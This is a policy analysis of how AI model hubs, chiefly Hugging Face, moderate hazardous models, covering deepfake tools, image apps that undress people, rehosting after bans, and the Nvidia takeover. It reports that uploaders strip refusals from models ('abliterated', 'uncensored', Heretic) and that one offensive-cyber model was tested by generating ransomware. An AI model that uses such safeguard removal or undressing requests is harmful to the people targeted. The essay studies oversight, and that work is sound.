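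The most detailed evidence of displacement comes from Civitai, which tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, many Civitai models appeared on CivArchive, which publishes no content policy. In *Monet*'s data, 79% of the models CivArchive added in April arrived that day.

In May Civitai went further and banned models of real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 files on the site and found that 15% were designed to reproduce a real person's likeness. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of non-consensual pornography, "at least temporarily".

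Civitai's users had already begun saving the models, organising on the chat service Discord. The effort grew when Civitai announced the ban and gave uploaders a short period before it deleted their files. Advance notice is fair to uploaders, but it gives everyone else time to make copies. Some users shared a program that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found more than 5,000 of the banned models there, out of at least 50,000 that Civitai had deleted. The uploaders had given them names such as "Test model", so to find one, a user had to enter its hash or its old name or link on a separate website.

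The journalist found about 10% of the deleted models on one other hub. The true survival rate is higher, because people also kept copies on their own computers and may have uploaded them to other sites. Archivists may have saved the most popular models first, in which case that 10% could account for much more than 10% of the demand. But someone who searched Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not have found these files, and a casual user might well have given up.

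*Monet* found 8,318 models on CivArchive, of which 997 (12%) were no longer on Civitai but were still available through CivArchive. The 12% is a share of CivArchive's models, so it doesn't show what share of the models Civitai removed are still available.

Models that Hugging Face refused would probably be harder to replace than Civitai's, for two reasons. First, Civitai's users could move their files to a bigger hub with free storage, whereas Hugging Face's users would have to move theirs to a smaller one. Second, larger models are harder to store. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that 80% of the models Civitai labelled "Celebrity" were LoRAs, which are small enough for a hobbyist to store thousands of them. The full weights of GLM-5.3 would be much harder for a hobbyist to store, though a criminal group with money would have less trouble.

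Copies of a refused model may also remain on the same hub. 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 for each original. If Hugging Face deleted only the original, the copies would remain, and they are usually easier to run on a home computer. But three accounts made 52% of the copies, so Hugging Face could remove about half of them by dealing with only those accounts. These counts are approximate, because 10a Labs used an AI model to classify the repositories and did not check its accuracy.

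No published study appears to compare a model's downloads from all sources before and after a hub removed it. Some of the data for such a study exist. Lambert and Brand have recorded Hugging Face's public download totals every day since July 2025, and Civitai gives a hash for each file, which would help researchers recognise exact copies elsewhere. One of the three accounts that made most of the compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. That account had made 936 copies, and a researcher could check whether downloads of equivalent copies rose after it disappeared. Transfers over BitTorrent and private chats would be much harder to count.

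### An estimate of lost reach

Without such a study, the effect of a refusal can only be illustrated with assumed numbers:

**reduction in reach = share of users who rely on the hub × (1 − share of those users who find the model elsewhere)**

If 80% of the people who want a model would get it from Hugging Face, and 70% of those people would find it elsewhere after a refusal, the refusal would reduce the model's reach by 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. Determined attackers would search harder. If 95% of the attackers who would have used Hugging Face found another copy, the refusal would reduce the model's reach among attackers by 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%.

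Whether 24% is worthwhile depends on who does the damage. If 1,000 people would misuse a model, 950 of them casual users and 50 determined, then on these assumptions the refusal stops 228 of the casual users and two of the determined ones. For an app that undresses people in photographs, where each user harms somebody, that would prevent a great deal of abuse. For a model that helps with hacking, one of the remaining 48 determined attackers might do more damage than all the casual users combined, in which case the refusal would achieve very little.

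The same formula applies to lawful users of a model that the hub wrongly refused. A teacher or a small business has less reason than a criminal to search obscure websites, and good reason to distrust what is there. If only 30% of them found the model elsewhere, it would lose 56% of its lawful audience. A refusal can therefore keep out a larger share of legitimate users than of the people it is meant to stop. The developer of a harmless model can, however, openly advertise a new address.

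Cooperation between hubs would limit the model's reach more than anything Hugging Face could do alone. If the other main hubs also refused the model, and the share of casual users who found it elsewhere fell from 70% to 40%, the reduction in reach would double from 24% to 48%, though determined attackers could still get the model through BitTorrent.

The estimate leaves out people who downloaded the model before the hub removed it. It also leaves out publicity, which can make a banned item more popular, as the operators of the Daily Stormer boasted after Cloudflare dropped their site. Both omissions make a removal look more effective than it is. Leaving out the benefit of delay has the opposite effect, because delaying an attacker gives defenders time to fix their software.

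### One judge or several

So far the hub's judgement has been taken as given. But hubs make mistakes, and the number of hubs affects which mistakes matter.

Suppose there are five hubs of equal size, and each wrongly accepts a hazardous model 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five refuse the model 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and at least one hosts it in the other 41% of cases. Even if only one hub accepts it, most people may still be able to get it. The four hubs that refuse serve 80% of users, but if 70% of those users look elsewhere and find the model, 76% of all potential users can still get it.

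A single dominant hub with the same error rate would accept the hazardous model only 10% of the time. But if it also wrongly refused 10% of harmless models, those models would lose their main outlet. With five independent hubs, all five would wrongly refuse a harmless model only once in 100,000 cases, so almost every harmless model would be hosted somewhere. Having several hubs decide independently protects harmless models but also makes it easier for hazardous ones to get through.

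*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. Several people can each take an action that affects everyone. They all want the best for everyone, but each has to estimate whether the action would do more good than harm, and the estimates contain errors. The most optimistic person acts, even if all the others think it is a bad idea. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin thought a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

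In the model, an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each of N people sees V plus a random error and acts if the total looks positive. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, each person wrongly acts with probability p = 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one of them does so is:

**P = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

This is the calculation that gave 41% for the five hubs. In the model, p depends on the action's true value and on how far people's estimates of it tend to be off. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1. One person would wrongly act about 16% of the time, but the chance that somebody acts rises to about 50% with four people and 58% with five. If the true value is −2, the chances are about 2% for one person and 11% for five. The curse is therefore worst for borderline cases. Five hubs would probably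 all recognise "Scam Caller", but one of them might well misjudge EchoVoice.

The reverse of the unilateralist's curse occurs when an action needs everyone's consent, so any one person can block it. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group blocks too many good proposals. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto. A dominant hub has something close to a veto over a model's main outlet, although the developer can still publish elsewhere.

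One way to lift the unilateralist's curse is to let a single member of the group decide. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a rule that only the tallest person may act. In the paper's simulation, this arbitrary rule does nearly as well as a much more complicated statistical method, because the decision no longer falls automatically to whoever is most optimistic. But nothing corrects the tallest person's own mistakes or biases. Hugging Face is in much the same position, since its size gives it the deciding voice but is no evidence of good judgement.

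Independent hubs could also allow for the unilateralist's curse themselves. A hub that hosts a model everyone else has refused should ask whether it knows something the others don't or has made the largest error. Bostrom and colleagues recommend acting only if the benefit seems to exceed a threshold, which rises with the number of people who could act. In their example, the threshold is 0.54 standard deviations for two people and 1 for four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, stresses that the curse does not apply to everyone in such a position, and that people who know they are fallible can adjust for it. Hugging Face could have treated Civitai's ban as a reason to examine the 5,000 files more closely, without automatically following the ban.

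*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another online essay, criticizes the theory, pointing out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support more conformity. Some things that most people opposed turned out well. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that existing institutions often deal with the problem. For example, a chemist who is too hopeful about a new drug does little harm, because later trials will find the side effects. He expects the curse to matter most for new technologies, for activities with little regulation, and for small chances of disaster. Hazardous models can fit all three descriptions, while most of the three million models on Hugging Face fit only the first two.

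The theory also assumes that everyone is trying to avoid harm. CivArchive publishes no rules about what it will list, so when it accepts a banned model, it isn't making the kind of error of judgement the theory requires. If one hub accepts everything, a hazardous model will always appear somewhere, however carefully the others choose.

### What happens when hubs share their judgement

The 41% figure depends on the hubs making mistakes independently, but they would often make the same ones. Their staff read the same news and respond to the same laws, and a model that is hard for one team to assess is probably hard for another. Shared rules would make their decisions more alike, and a shared classifier (a program that sorts models into hazardous and harmless) would do so even more.

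Suppose all five hubs adopted the same classifier, which was wrong 10% of the time, so that they always made the same decision. All five would accept 10% of hazardous models, whereas 41% would get onto at least one hub if the hubs made errors independently. All five would also reject 10% of harmless models.

Sharing decisions has different effects from sharing a classifier. *Monet* recommends exchanging hashes, which would have helped with the files from Civitai because the archivists' own website could look up models by hash. But if every hub automatically blocked anything that any one of them had listed, the most cautious hub would decide for all of them, and 41% of harmless models would be blocked everywhere. Requiring at least three of the five hubs to agree would be much safer.

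The table compares these arrangements, assuming that each hub, or the shared classifier, misjudges 10% of hazardous models and 10% of harmless ones, and that hubs judging models separately make independent mistakes.

| Arrangement | Hazardous model appears on at least one hub | Harmless model refused by every hub |
|---|---|---|
| One hub | 10% | 10% |
| Five hubs, each deciding for itself | 41% | 0.001% |
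| Five hubs using the same classifier | 10% | 10% |
| Five hubs, each able to block a model everywhere | 0.001% | 41% |
| Five hubs bound by a majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The majority vote is so accurate because three hubs must make independent mistakes to produce a wrong result. If all five hubs consulted the same classifier before voting, the error rate would rise back towards 10%. Hubs would therefore do better to share test results and evidence of misuse, then reach their own conclusions before voting. This would be slow and expensive, and a hub that had not joined could still host whatever the others refused.

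## How consistently hubs have applied their own rules

The 10% error rate in those calculations is an assumption. Nobody seems to have measured how often a real hub misjudges a model, so the evidence comes from a few cases, mostly involving Hugging Face, in which outsiders compared a hub's rules with what it was hosting. The journalists and campaigners who made these comparisons were looking for failures, so the cases show what kinds of mistakes hubs make but not how often they make them.

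### GPT-4chan and the first content policies

When GPT-4chan appeared on Hugging Face in 2022, the company's terms of service let it remove anything, but it had no content policy that covered such a model. The uploader had retrained GPT-J on a public collection of more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Gorwa and Veale quote a graduate student who tried the browser demo four times, using harmless tweets as prompts. The student reported that one reply was a single racial slur and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews.

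Three days after the upload, Delangue wrote on the model's discussion page that he found the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and that the company was still working on its ethical review process. He offered to keep the model up with disclaimers and no demo, but his staff later blocked the model.

Hugging Face had no rule to break here, so the charge of inconsistency doesn't quite fit. But nobody could have predicted the outcome, since even the chief executive's first answer was wrong. Nobody could have predicted GitHub's removal of the Exchange exploit a year earlier either.

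Hugging Face published a content policy that August. It gave guidelines for "human" content, such as comments, but only invited public feedback on "technical" content, meaning models and datasets, so uploaders still had no principles to check a model against. In June 2023 the company dropped the distinction and issued one list of restricted content for the whole site. Its staff also said they would consider where an artifact came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

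The 2023 list restricts content on different grounds. Some items depend on the content's purpose, such as sexual content "created for harassment", and others on its effects, such as content that "harms others". Several restrict content that "promotes" something, which Gorwa and Veale read as covering both a model's purpose and its use in practice. One item restricts content that promotes "high-risk activities", with examples ranging from weapons development to gambling and plagiarism. Taken literally, it could cover a program that coaches poker players or writes students' essays. Another covers anything that violates "any applicable law or regulation", apparently in any country. The list is so broad that Hugging Face can use it to justify almost any removal, and uploaders can't use it to predict what will be removed.

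### Sexual deepfake tools

The rule on sexual deepfakes is much more specific. By July 2025 Hugging Face's policy banned sexual content "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent", along with any sexual content involving minors.

Even this rule is harder to apply to models than to images. 404 Media, which traced more than 5,000 models banned by Civitai to Hugging Face that month, pointed out that a model reproducing someone's likeness makes sexual images only if a user asks for them. Two of the models depicted a president, whom people might want to mock, but most depicted female celebrities, and 404 Media's earlier reporting had shown people using such models to make sexual images without consent. The policy did not explicitly forbid likeness models, although a Hugging Face ethics group had listed "consentful" technology among its values. Hugging Face did not respond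 when 404 Media asked whether it planned to moderate the models.

About a week later, the AI news site Transformer found much less ambiguous files on Hugging Face. According to its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, dozens had names that stated their pornographic purpose, and most of those it examined were meant for use with pornographic image generators. One, which had been on Hugging Face for almost five months, was for making sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager in the sample pictures.

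Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, replied that the team "is always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and asked people to report anything they found. She did not say whether the company searched for such files itself or why it had not acted since 404 Media's story.

Transformer then sent Hugging Face links to every model it had described. By 24 July the company had removed some. Those still available included a video model whose description alluded to how the same actress looked at 15. The most prolific uploaders still had their accounts, and a brief further search found many more deepfake models on their pages.

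Nearly a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described more than a dozen files from a single user, all explicitly intended for making nude images of prominent people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. By then, Hugging Face had removed the image model of the actress and some or all of the other files from the accounts in the site's first investigation, but most of those accounts still appeared to be open. The company did not comment before publication.

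Hugging Face is easiest to excuse for hosting the disguised files from Civitai, because a moderator who opens a page called "Test model" has no reason to suspect anything. It has less excuse for hosting files whose names advertise pornography of a real person, since a simple text search would find many of them. Some files stayed up even after a journalist had sent the company their addresses, which is harder still to explain. Hugging Face did not say why. Its staff may have looked at those files and considered them acceptable, or they may never have finished the list.

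Leaving the accounts open also made the removals less useful, because uploaders could replace a deleted file the same day. According to *Deepfakes on Demand*, someone can train a typical deepfake model with as few as 20 pictures in about 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

Civitai has this problem too. The same study identified almost 35,000 deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The models targeted women in 96% of cases, including Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. These models were online despite both sites' terms.

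In July 2025 neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had explicitly banned the distribution of tools for making these images. Hugging Face's written rules were therefore stricter than a neutral host's would have been, but it behaved much like a neutral host until a journalist complained. By June 2026 the UK had passed a law against distributing the tools, but it had not yet taken effect. Once it does, even a neutral host will have to deal with these tools in the UK, so the failure to find files with obvious names matters whichever role a hub chooses.

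### AI Forensics and the image-editing Spaces

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes AI Forensics' study of Hugging Face's Spaces. Its headline figures come from three exercises with different samples.

On 25 June 2026 the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. They had the model GLM-5.2 read the source code of those that produced images or video. They reviewed nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter from a senator on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). In 3% of them the author had added a check on the output, usually a ready-made filter that blocks explicit images. None of the Spaces checked the visitor's request or uploaded picture.

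This figure covers only the safeguards that authors wrote into their apps. A model may refuse a request by itself, and Hugging Face may take down an app after a complaint, but neither would show up in the app's code. GLM-5.2 may also have misread some of the code. Because the researchers chose popular Spaces, the 3% does not describe all 1.5 million Spaces on the site.

The seven-out-of-nine result comes from manual tests of the models behind the image-editing Spaces ranked highest by default on Hugging Face. The researchers asked for a topless picture in six plain words and did not try to get around refusals. An app's own filter could have blocked a picture that the model produced, but the code audit suggests that few apps had such a filter. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of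 request.

Even this small sample is enough to show that Hugging Face's own ranking was leading visitors to models that would do what its policy prohibits.

The third exercise used several decoy Spaces, which received requests in 33 languages. Google's Gemma 4 model sorted the requests by subject, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. Sexual requests made up 73% of the total, and 83% of those asked to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. A recognisable person was involved in 3.6% of requests, and the researchers could not tell how many of the other pictures showed real people rather than AI-generated ones.

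The 73% is a doubtful lower bound, although Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it as one because they had not presented the decoys as sexual tools. Every visitor got an error message, and a visitor who reworded a request and tried again would have added another entry to the count. If people with sexual requests retried more often than people who wanted to restore an old photograph, the percentage is too high. Only a very large bias would make the problem trivial, though.

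### Hugging Face's reply

AI Forensics sent Hugging Face its findings before publication and included some of the company's feedback in the report. According to an AFP story in ABC Color, Hugging Face said it took the report seriously and would address any gaps it had exposed under its existing moderation practices. But the company objected that the report contained inaccurate claims that moderation was systematically absent, and that its methods produced many false positives and distorted the picture of the whole site.

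The first complaint is partly fair, because Hugging Face does remove content after people report it, and a study of app code can't detect that. The complaint about false positives could apply to the code audit and the sorting of requests, since AI models did most of the work in both. It hardly applies to the test of nine models, because a person reviewed each result.

Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Delangue two days after the study came out. Citing *Wired*, she wrote that Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and had said it was working on this. The company had also said that it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. According to Joint Economic Committee records, Hassan asked whether the company had tried either measure, what had prevented it, and how many Spaces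 it had removed. She requested answers by 20 August, and Hugging Face doesn't appear to have published any. Blick's *Après Grok, Hugging Face visé pour ses dérives sur l'IA* reported that France's high commissioner for childhood, Sarah El-Haïry, had referred the company to the European Commission, the police's online reporting service and the media regulator.

AI Forensics responded to the claim that this was impossible by building a detector. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) explains how one can work for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). A program sends an app a picture of a person and asks it to undress them, then checks whether the result is sexual and whether the face still matches the original. The face check is needed because an explicit image that doesn't resemble a particular person harms no one identifiable.

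The prototype can test many apps without human help because 83% of the 55 image-editing Spaces then trending used Gradio, a toolkit that lets other software send requests to an app. In August 2026 it found several Spaces that could undress people in images. Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge that the threshold for a matching face is arbitrary and that a nudity detector can miss degrading pictures in which the person stays dressed. The method also misses apps that produce a celebrity's likeness without a photograph. Bouchaud and Faddoul give no error rate, so they don't address the complaint about false positives.

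Hugging Face said it could not filter every request on the platform, while AI Forensics tested whether an app could be used for abuse. The company may be right that it can't filter every request and still be able to test apps. It could start by testing each app that rises on the trending list and having a person review the failures. Until it tries something like this, its inability to filter every request is a poor explanation for why the apps stay up.

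### One cybersecurity model removed, others left up

Hugging Face's policy also prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 the company took down a copy of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed, which the uploader had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber".

In November Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader was still offering another copy of GLM-5.3 with safeguards removed, though users had to accept conditions before downloading the files. The uploader claimed this copy refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The account also advertised an "unrestricted" version of another large open model, Kimi K3.1.

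These decisions are consistent if Hugging Face judges models by intended use, as the word "designed" in its policy suggests. Only the first model had a name indicating that it was for attacks, though the remaining copy of GLM-5.3 might be just as useful to an attacker.

This explanation fails for models from other uploaders. One, also derived from GLM-5.3, was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its creators said they had tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types). It was still on the site in November, as were others whose names advertised them for offensive security work. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and not the rest.

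Several innocent explanations are possible. Someone may have reported only the first model. "Offensive security" is also the usual term for lawfully testing a company's defences, so a moderator could accept one description as professional and reject another as criminal. The removal might also have been unrelated to hacking, since the policy covers breaches of a model's licence too. But unless the company gives its reason, other uploaders will probably conclude that they should choose less conspicuous names, which would make the rule harder to enforce.

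### Counting models with safeguards removed

Stokel-Walker also reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". Heretic is Weidmann's tool for removing refusals.

The figure counts labels that uploaders chose. It is evidence that these models are easy to find and that their makers feel no need to hide them. It is about 0.2% of the 2.9 million models that AI Forensics reported on the hub that month.

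The number of tagged models is a poor estimate of how many models lack safeguards. It leaves out altered models without one of the tags, and it may include models that still refuse many requests, because a tag is only the uploader's claim. Some entries may also be compressed copies of others. The 10a Labs count, which includes such copies, was 11,635. The two figures differ by a factor of nearly two, and differences in what was counted could explain the entire gap.

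The count also doesn't measure how often Hugging Face broke its own rules. The policy prohibits models designed for certain harmful purposes, and removing a model's refusals doesn't by itself establish such a purpose. A novelist may want an uncensored model because the original won't write a murder scene. All 6,500 models would be enforcement failures only if Hugging Face banned every model with its refusals removed, which it has not done. The count doesn't reflect use either, since a model with a million downloads counts the same as one that nobody has opened.

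A better measure would use a random sample of models from the whole hub. Several people who know the policy would judge each model separately, without knowing what Hugging Face had decided, and compare their answers with the hub's decisions. The sample would have to include models the hub had removed, which only the company can supply.

### Too little effort or too little judgement

Supporters of gatekeeping can say that Hugging Face acts mainly when the press embarrasses it, so the law should require it to look for violations and deal with them promptly. Supporters of neutral hosting can reply that a company that overlooks a file with a pornographic name shouldn't decide which hacking tools are too dangerous. Both sides cite the same failures but disagree about whether the hub doesn't try hard enough or can't tell which models break its rules. A legal duty would help with lack of effort,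 but it would lead a hub with poor judgment to make more bad decisions.

Researchers could test whether Hugging Face's searching or its judgement is at fault by sending it 100 models that clearly break a rule, along with 100 similar ones that don't, and recording what it does within two weeks. If it removes nearly all of the first group and leaves the second alone, its judgement is fine and the problem is its searching. If it removes some of each with no visible pattern, better searching won't help. Transformer's list was a rough version of this test, without the harmless models. Hugging Face removed only some of the models on it, which counts against the hub but doesn't show whether it reviewed the list carelessly or hadn't finished. A dated reason for each decision would show which.

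Researchers could also test whether moderators agree with one another. Two of them would review the same models without conferring. If each removes half, they will agree on 50% of cases by luck alone, so raw agreement is misleading. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

Agreement on 95% of undressing apps would give a very good kappa of 0.9. Agreement on 60% of cybersecurity models would give 0.2, not much better than chance. Results like these would support imposing a firm duty for undressing apps and giving moderators much less discretion over cybersecurity models. High agreement would not prove the moderators right, because they might share the same mistake.

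A variation would be to show moderators the same model twice, once with a medical description and once with a criminal one. If the description changes their decision, the hub is applying a test of intended use, which anyone can pass by lying about the model's purpose.

The most important missing evidence is how often hubs remove harmless models. Journalists look for dangerous files that are still online, and a researcher whose medical model is removed may never tell a reporter. Almost all of Hugging Face's known mistakes are therefore cases where it was too lenient. It may wrongly remove few models, or many that nobody has counted.

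A hub can satisfy a strict removal duty by taking down anything that looks suspicious. Suppose 1,000 models are reported, of which 200 break the rules, and the hub removes 60 of those along with 8 of the 800 harmless ones. A new law then leads it to remove 180 of the 200. If it now removes 16 harmless models, it could already tell the two kinds apart and lacked the incentive to act. If it removes 400, it is a poor judge of models, and the law has made it remove too many instead of too few. A study that counted only the rule-breaking models still online would find 20 in both cases.

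Gorwa and Veale note that the EU's Digital Services Act requires even platforms too small for its strictest rules to enforce their own terms proportionately. Hugging Face's record since then suggests that such a general duty achieves little unless somebody checks. Apple has imposed a more specific duty since October 2026. Developers whose apps host user-generated content must filter out intimate images made without consent, provide a way to report them and block abusive accounts, according to Engadget's *Apple updates App Store rules*. Those who don't fix a violation after a warning risk removal from the store. Apple's staff mostly have to decide whether an app has a working filter, which is much easier than predicting what users will do with the app. But Apple also reviews apps before they go on sale, and a hub that publishes uploads immediately would have to add that step or rely on checks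 afterwards.

The EU's ban on undressing systems, which was due to apply from 2 December 2026, lets researchers compare enforcement before and after a firmer rule. Bouchaud and Semenzin say it covers systems designed to make such images and systems without reasonable safeguards against them. It targets the companies that develop the systems and the people who use them, so it may affect hubs indirectly. Researchers could still repeat the test of the top-ranked image editors in a few months and count how many comply with the same six-word request. They should also check how many ordinary photo editors have disappeared from the hub in the meantime, and ask the developers why.

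## Commercial conflicts of interest

Hugging Face's uneven enforcement could come from too little effort, too little judgement, or commercial interests. A hub gains from hosting more models, so it has a reason to leave them up. The company that owns a hub may gain by restricting a rival's models. The payment and cloud companies a hub depends on may also insist on their own limits, whether or not the hub agrees.

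### What a hub earns from a larger catalogue

Hugging Face was bringing in roughly $150 million a year when Nvidia agreed to buy it, according to Fortune (2026). Its main source of income is cloud services for AI teams, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). Eric Hartford, who created the popular Dolphin family of uncensored models, gets no share of that income. "If I got a dollar for every download of Dolphin I'd be rich," he told Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*. Hugging Face paid little more than the cost of storage for a popular model and the visitors it attracted.

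Hugging Face's CEO, Clément Delangue, wants to go from 18 million users to 100 million within a few years. Removing models doesn't help the site grow, because it annoys uploaders and the people who wanted the models. Moderators also cost money. But most paying customers are companies, and a bank would rather not keep its private models on a site known for undressing apps. A hub that followed only its commercial interest would probably act quickly on problems that reached the news and slowly on everything else. Journalists found roughly this pattern at Hugging Face in 2025 and 2026, though a hub with good intentions and too few moderators might behave the same way.

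### The Nvidia agreement

Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, or about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue. Fortune concludes that Nvidia is paying more for the company's position at the centre of open-source AI than for its current business. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to a share scheme meant to keep employees, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

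Nvidia's deal for Hugging Face had not closed by 4 December, and Nvidia was still aiming to close it in the first half of 2027. Nvidia's ownership therefore can't explain anything Hugging Face has hosted or removed so far.

Before the deal, Delangue, posting on the hub as clem, welcomed Nvidia as a paying customer with almost 2,000 staff using the site. Nvidia is also the hub's largest contributor, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. Its Nemotron language models compete with other developers' open models, and it plans to release the first of a new generation in early 2027, according to Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*.

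Hugging Face's earlier investors were a more balanced group. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had raised $395 million in all. More than half of that came from a 2023 round, led by Salesforce's investment arm, that valued the company at $4.5 billion. Nvidia took part, but so did its competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. If the hub had tried to favour one chip maker, the others would have objected as shareholders. If the purchase closes, Nvidia's competitors will get a good price for their shares and lose that influence.

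The founders seem to have valued the balance. According to a Financial Times report that Forlini cites, they turned down $500 million from Nvidia in 2025 because the investment would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder. Delangue did not confirm the offer and said reports about the company's fundraising can be "quite far from reality".

He had also called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI, as HotHardware's *It's Official* recalls. Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal* reports that, when asked about competition concerns on a press call, he argued that the deal would spread power more widely. He said that companies that sell access to closed models now hold control, and that Nvidia's backing would give open models a better chance against them. He may well be right about open models as a group, but his argument doesn't address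 the concerns of an open-model developer who competes with Nemotron or a company that makes rival chips.

### What Nvidia promised and what it left out

Huang promised in his announcement that Hugging Face would stay open to the whole industry. Developers would choose their own models, software frameworks, cloud companies and chips, and would not need Nvidia hardware to build on the hub or deploy from it. The hub would keep supporting open models "from every model builder".

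Nvidia repeated some of this in a filing to the US securities regulator. According to Artificial Studio (2026), the filing commits Nvidia to keeping the platform open in line with Hugging Face's existing practices, including letting people upload and download the models they choose and supporting other chip makers. Companies take more care over a securities filing than a blog post, because investors and the regulator can take action against them for misleading statements. But the filing is not a contract with the hub's users, so an uploader probably couldn't enforce it.

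| Matter | What Nvidia has committed to | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Support for open models from every developer | Which models the hub's content policy excludes |
| Clouds | Developers choose their cloud and inference companies | Which company the site offers first |
| Chips | No requirement to use Nvidia's; support for other makers' | How soon and how well new rival chips work with the hub's software |
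| Ranking | Nothing specific | Whether Nvidia's own models get better placement |
| Default settings | No favouring of Nvidia hardware, as EconoTimes describes the plan | Which models the site suggests or preselects |
| Safety removals | Nothing beyond "existing practices" | Who decides, by what test, and whether Nvidia's models face the same one |

Nvidia's promise that people can upload whatever they choose is qualified by a reference to Hugging Face's existing practices, which matters most for hazardous models. Those practices include a very broad content policy, so Nvidia could keep its promise and still let the hub remove a great deal or very little. Without the qualification, the promise would sound like neutral hosting.

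Hartford worries about Transformers, the library of code that Hugging Face maintains and developers use to load and run models. He calls it "the gatekeeper for model releases" because a model with a new design is awkward to use until the library supports it. He thinks Hugging Face has leaned towards Nvidia's chips so far only because most people use them. Under Nvidia's ownership, he expects the people who run the library to have a reason to favour Nvidia and disfavour its competitors. He blames "the dynamics of ownership" for this and does not allege a conspiracy.

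Jeff Boudier, who runs product and growth at Hugging Face, said in Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA, Hugging Face a lancé un redoutable* in December that the purchase changes nothing for users. The company's record with other chip makers is somewhat reassuring. It has worked for five years with the Amazon team that designs Trainium chips, and it also works with Google and AMD. Dropping any of them would be obvious at once, but a slower response to AMD's bug reports would be much harder to spot.

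Justin Boitano, a vice-president at Nvidia, gave a commercial reason to believe the pledges. He said that the hub can grow only if developers trust it to let them work where they like, "so we are incentivized and motivated to keep this open and neutral". The argument is serious, since Nvidia would be foolish to pay almost $13 billion for a community and then drive it away. But it is more convincing for abuses that developers would notice than for small ones, especially as much of the software for running models at home now depends on the hub and leaving would be inconvenient.

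The pledges also depend on who runs Nvidia. Huang resigned as chief executive in November and returned 11 days later. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* describes doubts raised by his resignation about whether his successor would share his enthusiasm for open models. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026) reports that he owns about 3.6% of Nvidia and has no special voting shares. The company could therefore replace him again, and a new chief executive could decide not to keep the pledges Huang made in his blog post.

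### The Justice Department's questions

Reuters reported on 28 October, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the US Department of Justice was asking how Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would affect competition in AI. NDTV published the full report as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Officials asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a basic distribution point for AI, how Nvidia might use the hub to harm rivals, and whether owning it would give Nvidia leverage. They also asked about Hugging Face's competitors. Nvidia would have less power over developers if they could easily move to another hub.

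The questions came alongside a broader investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. In 2024, US officials were apparently worried that Nvidia penalised customers who also bought other companies' chips, according to Kirkwood's *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (2025). The department has since looked at several of Nvidia's acquisitions, including SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Nvidia promised to keep that software open too, so researchers could check how well it has kept a similar promise.

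The Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia's Hugging Face deal isn't evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to nothing. Nvidia declined to comment. The department may have to consider more than Nvidia's chips, because the company is also in talks to buy or invest further in Reflection AI, another maker of open models (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

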